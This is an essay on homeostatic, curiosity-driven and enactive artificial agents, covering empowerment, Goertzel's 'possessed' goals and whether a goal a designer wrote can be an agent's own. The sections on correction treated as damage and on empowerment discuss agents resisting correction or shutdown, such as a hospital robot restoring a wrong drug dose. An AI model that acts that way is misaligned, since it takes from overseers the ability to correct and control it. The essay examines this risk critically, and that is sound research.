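This reward has no term for information. A homeostatic agent searches for food because food will reduce its drive, so its sensing is a means to an end, as it is for the robot choosing between two doors to find a battery. The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, and Keramati and Gutkin leave the appeal of novelty to later work. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) suggest adding curiosity rewards to help a homeostatic agent explore. They also note that having several needs makes exploration harder, because an agent that has found water must keep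 using it while it searches for food.

Conflicting needs may also produce some exploration by themselves. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues built agents out of sub-agents, one for each bodily need, which competed to choose the next action. These agents explored without an added exploration reward, presumably because the sub-agent for thirst could lead the agent to places that the one for hunger would not have chosen. They also coped better with changing surroundings than agents that combined all their needs into a single measure.

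### Why a living thing has something at stake

The agent that started at 30 had no body that would fail if its level went wrong. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) therefore treats set points as levels an agent needs to stay viable rather than arbitrary numbers. Enactivists go further and ask what kind of system can need anything. They hold that minds develop from the way living things maintain themselves.

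Their starting point is self-production, or autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described in the 1970s. Chemical reactions inside a cell make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. This arrangement is precarious because the parts constantly break down and each process would stop without the others, so a cell has to keep working to survive.

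Varela used bacteria that swim towards sugar to explain how an organism's surroundings acquire meaning from what it needs to keep itself going. Enactivists call this sense-making. Sugar is food only in relation to a cell whose metabolism uses it. Swimming is also active sensing, since the bacterium has to move to find out whether the sugar is getting more concentrated.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production isn't enough for sense-making. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, and that alone doesn't explain why it would treat one living condition as better than another. He therefore added a requirement of adaptivity, meaning that a system can detect when it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and change its behaviour before reaching it. A bacterium that swam differently as its energy ran low would be adaptive in this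 sense.

In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to robots in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. Many roboticists had tried to give programs a more meaningful relation to the world by putting them in bodies, so that what a robot did changed what it sensed next. Froese and Ziemke argued that this closed loop of sensing and acting is necessary but insufficient. A robot with two light sensors and two wheels can steer towards a lamp, correcting its course as it goes. Reaching the lamp makes no difference to whether the robot continues to exist, so the lamp matters only to the people who built or watch the robot. Froese and Ziemke set two further requirements:

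- The system must generate and maintain its own identity as a distinct system.
- It must actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings in relation to the limits of its own viability.

A robot that drives to a charger when its battery runs low comes closer to meeting these conditions. If it fails, though, it only stops. Its parts stay intact and anyone can recharge it a week later, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy eventually falls apart. It is a separate question whether a battery limit an engineer set could ever count as the robot's own.

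Di Paolo had tried an intermediate design in 2000. He evolved simulated light-seeking robots whose artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity left a certain range. After he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first steered away from the light, but some eventually learned to approach it again, although they had not evolved with swapped sensors. The range made the robots adaptable without giving them a need for light. Keeping neural activity within the range was linked to reaching the light only because Di Paolo had selected robots for both.

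Froese and Ziemke left engineers the challenge of building self-producing artificial systems. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes one way to attempt this, using a population of software units that maintain themselves, reproduce and die. It predicts that such units would develop their own motivation, whereas engineers now have to add curiosity rewards, but this is still speculative.

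### Why an agent that can die would keep its options open

In an ordinary simulation, an agent that dies starts again. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent would learn to do if it could not restart. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a terminal state, meaning a state it can do nothing to recover from.

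An agent's empowerment is the maximum information its actions can provide about what it will sense next. It is zero in a terminal state, where every action has the same result. Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that higher empowerment should on average mean a better chance of staying alive. An agent that has to persist for a long time in an unpredictable world would then seek control and keep many possible futures open in order to survive. Salge, Glackin and Polani's empowerment agents behave similarly, but they seek control because their objective rewards it directly.

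How far ahead the agent looks can affect whether it avoids danger. Suppose an agent on a grid, which can stay put or move in four directions, stands beside a pit one square wide. If it looks one move ahead, it has five possible results, counting a fall. Its empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as in the open, so it has no reason to step back from the edge. If it looks two moves ahead, it can reach 13 squares from the open floor but only 12 from beside the pit, because it can't cross the pit to the square beyond. Its empowerment is then 3.70 bits in the open and 3.58 beside the pit, which gives it a reason to step back.

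Keeping options open and staying alive can also conflict. A bear in its winter den has very few options, but it would be more likely to starve if it went out to look for more. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that empowerment and survival go together on average, and their case is theoretical, without new simulations. They cite as support the maximum occupancy agents that headed for food when their energy ran low, but those agents maximised the variety of their behaviour rather than their empowerment.

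Christov-Moore and colleagues also want agents to be vulnerable, meaning that damage or shortage makes it harder for them to avoid death. One design they suggest is to make a sensor's resolution depend on the agent's energy. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes the same loop, in which an agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself.

That design would change when an agent ought to look. For example, a robot might have enough charge for one last trip, to one of two rooms, and need its camera to work out which room has the charger. If the camera is right 90% of the time with a healthy battery but only 60% of the time when the battery is nearly empty, waiting until then to look lowers the robot's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. The robot also has a reason to check the camera itself, since a plan that depends on seeing clearly will not work if the lens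 is cracked. Christov-Moore and colleagues likewise argue that an embodied agent's model of the world has to include the condition of its own sensors and motors.

### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back*, a July 2026 post, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defends a version of value maintenance that does not require a living body. He imagines deleting the sentence that states an AI system's goal. If the goal was only a line in a chatbot's prompt, nothing would restore it. But he thinks a person's honesty would return, because it also depends on what the person notices, what they remember about past lies, and how they get on with other people.

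He distinguishes three ways of having a goal:

1. A goal is stored if a statement of it exists somewhere in the system.
2. It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself do not drift away from it.
3. It is possessed if, after someone deletes the statement, the system's own reasoning, memory and repair processes restore a roughly equivalent goal that once again controls what the system does.

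Goertzel's earlier paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), proposed goals about goals, which would keep a system that rewrites itself from losing its original aims, or at least control how fast they change. Possession extends this to changes the system doesn't choose, such as forgetting, damage and tampering.

Goertzel describes possession of a goal using a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from holding its goal securely. The number is zero when the goal is fully connected to memory and action. The system possesses the goal if its ordinary operation keeps bringing the number back down, and if damage raises it only in proportion to the damage's severity. Mathematicians use such functions to show that a disturbed system returns to rest.

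The dial also shows how a system could lose its values gradually. Say each round of changes and damage raises the reading by 10. If repair can lower it by 12 before the next round, the reading returns to zero every time. If repair lowers it by only 8, the reading climbs by a net 2 each round and reaches 100 during the 46th, though no single round did much harm. Goertzel concludes that a system should check whether repair is keeping up before it allows itself another change. It also needs both a check on deliberate changes, because one large change could destroy the goal, and a web of memories from which the goal can regrow as wear and forgetting slowly erode it.

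These results are mathematical proofs, and the experiments have not been done yet. Goertzel proposes copying a system, deleting the goal's statement or some of its supporting memories from the copy, and timing how long the goal takes to recover. A goal's "regenerative depth" would be the amount of damage it can recover from, which nobody has measured for any goal. He says that his OmegaClaw agents can possess goals and that his OpenClaw agents do so to a much lesser degree. He bases this on how memory guides their actions, not on a deletion test.

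A goal can also return for trivial reasons. For example, a short script could check a robot's goal file every second and restore it from a backup if it were missing. Goertzel would presumably exclude this, since he wants the system's own thinking and memory to restore the goal, but recovery time alone would not distinguish the two mechanisms.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a related problem in Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns hold their shape when disturbed. Francis Heylighen proposes that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same condition after disturbances. A ball in a bowl also does this, but Heylighen excludes it by counting only systems that are far from equilibrium, which need a continual supply of energy. A running computer also needs a continual supply of energy, so his restriction would not obviously exclude the script.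 The paper leaves open whether the way a system recovers is enough to measure how goal-directed it is.

### When upkeep calls for less exploration

Curiosity methods reward changes in what an agent knows or controls. In a world with an endless supply of new rooms, an agent rewarded for learning can explore indefinitely, and an empowerment agent can always benefit from more control. Homeostatic agents try to keep their internal levels within a range. Once those levels are right, the agents gain nothing from more food, and overshooting reduces their reward. Goertzel's systems try to preserve a disposition, and they have nothing to correct when their measured departure from it is zero.

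An agent rewarded only for information and a homeostatic agent can choose differently when exploring is risky. Every morning an animal wakes with an energy level of 60. A familiar patch of berries adds 20, and an unfamiliar patch adds either 40 or nothing, with equal probability. Visiting the unfamiliar patch yields 1 bit of information and visiting the familiar one yields none, so an agent rewarded only for information goes to the unfamiliar patch. A homeostatic agent tries to reduce its drive, measured here as the squared distance between its energy level and a set point of 100. The familiar patch leaves a drive of 400, while the unfamiliar patch leaves either 0 or 1,600, an average of 800, so a homeostatic agent planning only one day ahead goes to the familiar patch.

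Exploring can be worthwhile if the animal plans for more days. After one visit it knows which patch is better, so its average drive on each later day is 200 instead of 400. Two later days make up for the extra 400 on the first day, so exploring lowers the animal's total drive if it stays for more than three days in all. The value of exploring also depends on the animal's needs. If a single day without food would kill it, visiting the new patch would carry a 50% chance of death, and the animal would have good reason to stay away however much it could learn.

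Upkeep can also compete with exploration for computing time. In Goertzel's design, repair processes share limited resources with everything else the system does, so an attacker could weaken a goal by keeping the system too busy to repair it. He therefore wants designers to reserve a minimum share of those resources for repair. A system with fixed computing resources would have less left for exploring while it recovered from damage.

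### Play and long-term aims

Survival seems too narrow a goal to explain much of what people and animals do. Crows have been known to slide down snowy roofs for no obvious benefit, and a well-fed child will build a tower and knock it over. A novelist may ruin her health working on a book for ten years. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves.

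One reply is to add more set points. Yoshida and colleagues cite a suggestion that people set themselves financial targets that work like set points, and evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates food intake. But a theorist who can add a set point for every activity can explain any behaviour after the fact. A set point for play would at least have to lead to a prediction, such as that animals play more after a period without it.

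Another reply is that play is useful later. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn how the world works to keep its options open over a long period, and knocking down towers may teach a child something about balance. This explanation fits the child but not the novelist, whose options shrink as her health gets worse.

Enactivists can say that the novelist is keeping up something other than her body. Di Paolo has argued that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves, since each day's practice makes the next day's more likely. The woman who spent forty years on her father's orchard would be an example. This account covers long-term aims better than bodily survival does, but it also weakens the argument from precariousness. A person can survive the end of her way of life, so its dependence on her activity doesn't by itself explain why she should care about it.

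Designers can also give an agent a separate goal of exploring. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) uses a framework called MetaMo, which has two opposing top-level goals. One favours self-preservation and a continuous identity, and the other exploration, growth and openness to change. Such an agent might well play. But adding this goal means accepting the objection, because exploration no longer follows from the need for upkeep.

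### Correction treated as damage

An agent that defends its values may defend them against people who want to correct it. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Goertzel's post. The dial measures distance from the system's current goal and doesn't distinguish damage from improvement. An agent that possesses its goal more securely is also harder to correct. For example, suppose a hospital robot has learned to give a drug at the dose on an old label. If the label turns out to be wrong and a nurse changes the dose in the robot's instructions, the robot may treat the change as damage and use its memories of hundreds of earlier doses to restore the old one.

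Goertzel's system would allow deliberate changes to its goals as long as repair kept up with the disruption they caused, and the nurse could change the dose that way instead of simply editing the instructions. But this check doesn't establish whether the new dose is right. Someone still has to decide which changes are corrections, and the robot has to accept that decision.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share some of people's priorities. They also suggest that such agents could come to care for others, but in a simulation they cite, vulnerability alone was not enough. Agents that had to meet their own needs and could see their partners' needs helped only when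 their drive also included how far their partners were from their set points.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, disputes the objection's assumption that an agent with its own values must defend them at all costs. He argues that self-preservation "come what may" is not the essence of agency, and compares rigid devotion to one's present form to cancer. Living things regularly revise what they regulate. People change their habits, sometimes to change what they want, and even innate fears can weaken permanently under the right conditions. Kiefer thinks this is possible because a living agent's goals are relatively stable patterns in a physical system that always varies somewhat, so no level of control is completely fixed.

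This shows that an agent can have values of its own without holding them rigidly, but not that it will change them in the way people want. A teenager who rethinks everything his parents taught him is very open to change, but may be less inclined to do what they say. Kiefer grants that his conditions for shared values are broad enough to include plankton, and that agreement on particular goals also depends on things like culture and learning.

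His reply also doesn't cover Goertzel's software, because he denies that programs on ordinary digital computers have real motivation. In his view, a program that considered changing its reward function would still judge the change by the existing one. If that is right, the hospital robot would judge the nurse's correction by the goal she was trying to correct.

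## Is a goal the agent's own if a designer wrote it?

Critics of curiosity methods object that, however inquisitive a robot looks, a person decided in advance what would count as success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, grant that agents can move strategically to gain information, but say that this exploration "remains instrumental" because it serves predefined objectives and not goals the agent has set for itself. They think a truly autonomous agent would act to maintain its values instead.

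### The argument from predefined objectives

Zhang and colleagues make this point in passing. A fuller version of the argument might run as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, a designer fixes a score for its behaviour.
2. The agent makes each exploratory movement because it expects the movement to raise the score.
3. Whatever an agent does to raise a score is a means to the objective that the score expresses.
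4. So all the agent's exploration is a means to the designer's objective, and none of it serves a goal of the agent's own.

The first premise holds for nearly every robot described so far. The second fits a planner better than it fits a network that copies people's head movements. Most of the argument's problems are in the third premise.

Suppose two robots turn their cameras towards a painted wall. One needs a battery, and the other earns a point for every bit of information it collects. Turning the camera is a means for both, since neither is scored on camera movements. The wall's colour has no value of information for the first robot because knowing it doesn't help to find a battery, but learning it raises the second robot's score. The second robot therefore seeks information as an end, whereas the first seeks it only to find a battery.

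The third premise is therefore true of the movements but false of the information the second robot gets from them. That information is a final goal within the robot's objective, and the fact that a designer wrote the objective doesn't make the information a means to something else.

The conclusion also uses "the designer's objective" to mean both the score the designer wrote and the designer's reason for writing it. A company might build the second robot to advertise its cameras. The robot's curiosity would then help sell cameras, although its score doesn't include sales.

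Whether an agent seeks information as a means or as an end is separate from whether its goal came from outside, and all four combinations seem possible. The battery robot seeks information as a means to a goal its designer gave it, while the curious robot has information as a final goal, also from a designer. A fox sniffing for voles seeks information as a means to food, but most people would say the hunger is its own. A child who turns over a stone just to see what is there seems to have a final goal of her own.

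A defender of the argument could drop the word "instrumental" and say only that a goal cannot be the agent's own if a designer fixed it. This version is stronger, but the defender still has to explain why an outside origin matters so much. An agent that picks its own goals must use some standard to pick them. If somebody else supplied the standard, the same objection applies. If the agent picked the standard, it must have used an earlier one, and this chain has to end because no agent has been making choices forever. So either nothing has goals of its own, or a goal can be an agent's own even if the agent did not create it from scratch.

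### Whether a curious agent sets its own standard

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) divide the question of autonomy into whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside.

An image classifier meets neither condition, because it can't check its label for a picture until somebody supplies the right one. A controller that holds a drone at a height of 10 metres can measure at every moment how far the drone is from that height. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate how well a long course of action turned out. Both evaluate their own performance, but somebody else chose the target height and the reward function.

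Rafiee and Sutton think that curiosity rewards and active inference make evaluation more the agent's own, because they fix the standards for success less rigidly in advance. They still conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized", because it would require the standards to arise from the agent's own organisation. Their conclusion carries some weight because Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and is not hostile to the field.

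The programmers of a robot that earns rewards for learning progress decided that its prediction errors should fall, but they did not decide that it should spend an afternoon stacking blocks. That depended on what it had already learned and what it still found difficult. Similarly, a woman who loves chess never decided to enjoy getting better at things, but we would normally say that the love of chess is hers.

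A preference doesn't become the robot's own just because no designer chose it, either. In random network distillation, a random number generator sets the weights of the target network, so nobody chose which of two equally unfamiliar views would give more reward. If the robot prefers one of those views, that preference is no more its own than one a programmer typed in.

In their second question, Rafiee and Sutton consider a standard that comes from the agent and one that comes from outside, but not one that came from outside and that the agent now keeps up. Their account of living things is compatible with this third kind, since it stresses that an organism must continually maintain itself, and no organism started itself. They ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern the battery, the hardware or what the machine has learned to do, but leave the question open.

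### Rewards that evolution wrote

Animals did not choose what they find rewarding. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat rewards as products of evolution and ask which ones evolution would favour.

Singh and colleagues separate fitness from reward. Fitness stands for an animal's reproductive success, which the animal never observes. The reward is what the animal learns to pursue during its life. To compare reward functions, the experimenter gives each one to simulated agents, lets them learn, and measures the fitness they achieve. The best reward function is the one whose agents achieve the highest fitness, even if the function doesn't include fitness. The researchers found a range of reward functions that did better than rewarding fitness directly, even in simple problems.

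In a made-up example, an animal lives for 100 days on a beach where the shells contain food only from day 51. Learning to open a shell takes 30 days of practice, and a skilled animal gets one meal a day. If only eating is rewarding, the animal ignores the empty shells, starts practising on day 51 when it smells food, and gets 20 meals before it dies. If prying things open is also rewarding, it practises on empty shells from the first day and gets 50 meals. Selection based only on meals will therefore favour the animal that also finds prying things open rewarding.

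Animals evolved to pry because prying is useful, but for the animal it is a final goal, as information may be for a curious monkey. Similarly, a designer may add curiosity to a robot hoping to make it more useful later, while for the robot, gaining information may be a final goal.

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let reward functions evolve through simulated births and deaths. Agents that maintained their energy lived longer and had more children. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with random changes, then used reinforcement learning to pursue those rewards. Over the generations, rewards for food evolved. Nobody wrote the final reward functions, so the first premise of the argument from predefined objectives is false of these agents. But Kanagawa and Doya did write the rules of the world that selected those functions, and no agent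 chose the one it was born with.

A goal can evidently be an agent's own even when it comes from someone else's plan. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, but a collie may try to herd ducks or children that no shepherd wants herded, and it would be odd to say that the collie doesn't really want to. So a robot's curiosity isn't disqualified just because an engineer, unlike evolution, has purposes. If an outside origin alone were enough to disqualify a goal, an animal's hunger would be disqualified too.

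This removes one objection to curiosity methods without showing that a curious robot has goals of its own. The collie is alive and may enjoy herding. If that is what makes herding the collie's own goal, the robot's goals may still not be its own.

### Whether survival is a special goal

Supporters of value maintenance face the same question about where an agent's goals come from. In homeostatic learning, the reward depends on set points, which somebody has to write in a simulation. If a programmer changes an energy set point from 100 to 150, the simulated animal will eat until it reaches 150. Like a curious robot rewarded for information, it does not choose what it is rewarded for.

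In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and think that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital world could demand as much intelligence. They also say that creating new goals autonomously is a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general. In their view, a program that cares about nothing and does only as instructed could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

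Their argument is about intelligence, though, and an agent can be intelligent in pursuing a goal that isn't its own. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent that must earn a set amount of money online in a fixed time. A human sets the goal and does what the agent asks, such as getting past a website's bot check. They also assume that energy and computing are practically free. If the agent earns nothing, it can keep running and take on another task, whereas an animal that fails to feed itself can't go on as before.

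If the agent instead had to pay rent on its server from its earnings, it would be switched off when it couldn't pay, so its survival would depend on money as an animal's depends on food. An enactivist could reply that paying rent isn't self-production, because the agent's work doesn't make or repair its circuits, and the server's owner could keep it running without payment. In a cell, by contrast, the chemistry makes the parts that carry it out.

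Ma and Narayanan are right that a designer can write survival down as one more objective, but doing so doesn't give the agent a body that falls apart when it fails. An agent with such a body depends on its goal differently from an agent without one, regardless of who set the goal.

### Who started it and who keeps it going

Supporters of value maintenance do best to stop looking for a goal with no outside origin. A woman who took over her father's orchard got the goal from him, but she would keep pursuing it even if he had been dead for thirty years. A goal can also start within someone and fail to last, as many New Year's resolutions do.

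A goal that outlasts its author isn't necessarily the agent's own, since a robot's reward file can outlast its author too. The woman's goal is different because it would probably fade if she stopped working on the orchard.

A program can have a goal that depends on its activity in this way. Suppose a robot's preference for polishing brass weakens by 10% a day but gains one point each time the robot polishes something. If it polishes once a day, the preference settles at 10 points, where the daily gain equals the daily loss. If it stops, the preference falls by half in about a week. The designer wrote this rule and may also have started the robot polishing, but after that the preference lasts only as long as the robot keeps acting on it.

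The example supports value maintenance against the objection that a goal can't be the agent's own if a designer wrote it. But value maintenance may count too many goals as the agent's own. A smoker's craving lasts partly because he keeps smoking, yet he may wish he didn't have it and feel that it controls him. Defenders of value maintenance need to explain why the craving is still his own, or add a further condition for ownership, such as that the goal fits with the rest of what he cares about.

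### Whether empowerment can do the job

Empowerment looks like a promising goal for an agent that has to keep itself going, since it measures what the agent can still do. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment can meet Froese and Ziemke's two requirements: that a system generates its own identity, and that it regulates its behaviour in relation to the limits of its viability.

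Guckelsberger and Salge start from the case of zero empowerment, in which an agent has no influence over what it senses. Such an agent can do nothing to get energy or repair itself, so it will eventually fall apart unless somebody helps. Zero empowerment therefore marks the limit of viability. It does so more reliably than a battery gauge, because a robot that is switched off always has zero empowerment, even if its battery is full. They accept that a robot would try to stop people from switching it off if it maintained its empowerment.

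An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also keeps its ability to do so in future. Guckelsberger and Salge intend this circularity and compare it with autopoiesis, the self-production of a living cell.

For the second requirement, the agent also has to distinguish safer conditions from riskier ones before it is too late. They give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge in the wind. It is equally undamaged in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge a gust is more likely to blow it off. To put numbers on this, suppose the agent has five actions with five distinguishable results, and a gust can send it into the river whatever it does. If the probability of this is $p$, its empowerment is

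$$\mathcal{E} = (1-p)\log_2 5$$

This gives 2.30 bits in the middle, where $p = 0.01$, and 1.86 bits at the edge, where $p = 0.2$, so the agent moves to the middle.

But suppose the edge has levers that raise the number of distinguishable results there to eight. Empowerment at the edge is then $0.8 \times \log_2 8 = 2.4$ bits, and an agent that looks one step ahead goes there despite a 20% chance of death. Looking further ahead could change its choice, since an agent in the river can't pull levers later. Death lowers empowerment by removing options, so an agent that maximizes empowerment won't always put avoiding death first.

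Measuring empowerment over too short a time can also mislead. A patient under anaesthetic cannot influence what she senses for an hour, but she is breathing and will wake up. Measured over a few minutes, her empowerment would be zero, the same as a dead person's.

Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment doesn't put an agent in a precarious position; the designer or the environment has to do that. They also concede that their argument assumes the system already has a boundary between itself and the world, although producing such a boundary is part of what autopoiesis means. They admit that empowerment isn't truly emergent here, but call it "sufficiently intrinsic" because an agent can calculate it from its own actions and sensors, whatever kind of body it has.

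That makes empowerment general, but not the agent's own. If somebody deleted the formula from the robot, it would have no reason to restore it. A rich man may work hard to keep every option open, including giving his money away and never thinking about it again. The circle in their argument likewise maintains an ability rather than an aim.

Guckelsberger and Salge also suggest that a designer could use empowerment indirectly, as a guide to which environments might lead an agent to develop needs of its own. Those needs would then come from the agent's life in its environment, as the rewards of Kanagawa and Doya's agents did, and nobody would have to write an empowerment formula into the agent. This seems to fit the enactive requirements better, though they propose it without having built such an agent.

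### Habits in place of metabolism

Building a machine that produces its own parts is very hard, so some enactivists would start with habits. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask whether the free energy principle could describe an agent whose habits give it values of its own. One of their examples is drinking coffee in the morning. The habit depends on nerves, muscles and a kitchen, which the drinker has arranged around it, and it weakens if she stops. A habit doesn't have to aid survival, and another of their examples, smoking, harms it. They call an agent with a network of such habits autonomous in its sensing and movement.

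The free energy principle applies to so many systems that it can't by itself distinguish such agents from other things. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step, and a theorist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, an agent compares possible courses of action by their expected free energy and can change its relation to its surroundings, which a pendulum can't do.

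Kiverstein and colleagues then sketch how the theory might describe a system whose parts keep each other going. Each part has a boundary through which it senses and acts. One part supports another if its actions keep the other's sensory states in the range the other needs. The heart and lungs would be an example, since the lungs supply the heart muscle with oxygen and the heart pumps blood to the lungs. If enough parts support each other like this, the whole system keeps itself going. They offer this as an informal argument and leave the mathematical models to later work.

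Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a bacterium simulated by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It can run forwards or tumble into a new direction, and it prefers to sense a rising concentration of food. At first it tumbles partly to learn what tumbling does. As it has less left to learn, running becomes the better choice whenever the concentration is rising. Kiverstein and colleagues see a minimal form of agency in the bacterium because it uses changes in free energy as feedback about how well it is doing.

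Kiverstein and colleagues describe an agent's exploration as serving its goals, since the agent improves its model in order to control what it senses. This conflicts with the view of Zhang and colleagues, who treat instrumental exploration as a sign that an agent lacks autonomy. If Kiverstein and colleagues are right, an autonomous agent would often explore as a means to its own goals.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer doubt that the theory's mathematics suits living things at all, because it describes systems that keep returning to the same range of states and whose behavior doesn't depend on how they got there. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly doesn't return to its earlier states, and a person who learns to swim is permanently changed. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that an agent that balances exploring against pursuing its goals never settles into one state,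 so its history can keep shaping it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built formal models to show this.

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that, in simple linear systems, the equations of free-energy theory hold only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. But on the enactive account, an agent has to be the one that regulates the exchange. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealisations, which a real system can break for a while and still satisfy on average. This may rescue the theory as a description, but it doesn't show that minimising free energy makes an agent autonomous.

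They also question whether their own example is autonomous, since a model of autonomy may not be autonomous, just as a model of a storm isn't wet. The simulated bacterium has no body to feed, and it would run just as well if it never found any food. Froese, one of the paper's three authors, and Shigeru Taguchi had already argued in 2019 that simulated agents can only act as if they had standards of their own, because their existence does not depend on what they do.

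That objection is strong against the bacterium but weaker against the brass-polishing robot, because the robot's preference actually fades and doesn't just represent another preference that would. The robot still lacks a body that depends on the polishing, and enactivists who start from metabolism disagree with those who start from habits about whether that matters.

### A household robot with seven values

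Zhang and colleagues built an agent to show what they would like to see in place of information-seeking. Called ValuePlanner, it lives alone in a simulated house and receives no tasks. It has seven values, which they adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Two concern security, of the body and of the home. The others are hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the house) and enrichment (making everyday activities more satisfying). A list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ says how much each value matters to a particular agent, and the agent tries to maximise

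$$\Delta V = \sum_t \mathbf{w}^{\top} \Delta \mathbf{V}_t$$

where $\Delta \mathbf{V}_t$ lists how much each step adds to each value. One language model proposes goals such as a clean table, and a second criticises the proposal. A conventional planner then works out the actions.

Suppose tidying a room adds 5 to stewardship, while looking into an unfamiliar cupboard adds 1 to stewardship and 6 to stimulation. An agent with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for stimulation scores tidying at 4 and the cupboard at 2, so it tidies. If somebody swaps the weights, the scores become 1 and 5, and it looks into the cupboard. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that they can create different personalities just by changing the weights $\mathbf{w}$.

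The tests covered five personalities, each in two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. ValuePlanner gained 17.1 points of value on average, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other methods, and used about 16 kinds of action, while the others used at most 11. It was no better than the others at showing which values it had. A language model did the scoring, though 13 people who compared pairs of runs tended to agree with it.

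These results show that ValuePlanner acts in line with its value weights, but a conscientious butler could also act in line with his employer's values. ValuePlanner's activity maintains the house, while its weights stay fixed whatever it does. Zhang and colleagues use "value maintenance" to mean acting in keeping with one's values, but the enactivists and Goertzel ask for more than that.

The goals of Zhang and colleagues' own agent count as predefined under the standard they apply to curiosity methods. The agent also has a curiosity reward, since they define stimulation as a desire for novelty and exploration. But it has little to find, because its instructions include a complete list of available objects and a statement that it doesn't need to search. The experiment therefore can't show whether acting from values makes an agent better at looking for things.

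### Five agents compared

The table puts the three questions about purpose, origin and upkeep to five kinds of agent.

| Agent | What is the looking for? | Who fixed the goal? | What keeps the goal in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View planner | A complete scan, which somebody else will use | The designer | A stored score |
| Curiosity agent | Information, novelty or learning for its own sake, or a task if the reward is only a bonus | The designer, though experience decides what is interesting | A stored rule |
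| Active-inference agent | Preferred outcomes and information | Usually the designer, sometimes the agent's experience | Stored preferences, or possibly the agent's own activity |
| Homeostatic agent | Meeting its needs | An engineer for a program, evolution for an animal | A stored set point in a program, a living body in an animal |
| ValuePlanner | Little, since it has a list of objects, but stimulation rewards exploring | Zhang and colleagues | Stored weights |

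Whether information is a means or a final goal for the view planner depends on whose purpose we mean, as it did for the robot that mapped a building for an architect. An engineer may want the scan to make a spare part, but within the planner's score, information is a final goal.

The active-inference agent, a simulated infant with a sticker on its arm, is the hardest to place in the last column. It learned its preferences while moving at random, so its later behaviour did not sustain them. It might have if the agent had kept learning while it acted. Removing stickers would keep its arm bare, a bare arm would stay familiar, and the agent would go on removing stickers. Its preference would then depend on its activity, as the brass-polishing robot's does.

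The question has two answers for a homeostatic agent because the same equation can describe a program and an animal. An animal loses its set point when it dies, but a program's set point remains after any number of simulated deaths. A robot could fall somewhere between them. Suppose an engineer stores a robot's battery set point in memory that is erased when the power fails. The robot then has to recharge to keep the goal of recharging. If a goal is an agent's own whenever the agent's activity sustains it, this goal is the robot's own, even though the engineer changed only one chip. An enactivist can reply that a flat battery still leaves the rest of the robot intact. Ownership would then come in degrees, according to how much of the agent depends on meeting the goal.

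## What experiments can show about why an agent looks

An engineer can find out why a view planner moves its camera by reading the formula it uses to score views. A mouse's goals can't be read this way, and the numbers inside a language model don't include a readable list of its goals. Researchers have to infer why these agents look from what they do, and the same behaviour can have different reasons.

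Suppose three robots each face the two doors, with a battery equally likely to be behind either one. A look is right 80% of the time and subtracts 0.2 from a robot's score. The first robot scores 1 for finding the battery and the second scores 1 for every bit of information, so looking raises the expected score of both. The third has no score and looks because the people it learned from always looked first. An observer could not tell the three apart even after watching them a thousand times. But if an experimenter keeps repainting the wall in one of eight colours, only the second robot has a reason to check it.

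Electric fish dart about more in the dark, but this also doesn't show why they move, because holding a position and finding out one's position can require the same movements. A good fit to active inference doesn't show why an agent looks either, since the theory can also describe a robot rewarded only for fetching mugs.

### Five tests and what each view predicts

An experimenter can separate the reasons by creating a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. There are at least five ways to do this:

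1. Make the information useless for the task, so that no answer could improve the agent's choice.
2. Put a price on the information, such as a smaller meal.
3. Change the reward for the task and leave the information as it was.
4. Remove the task.
5. Delete the agent's goal and see whether it comes back.

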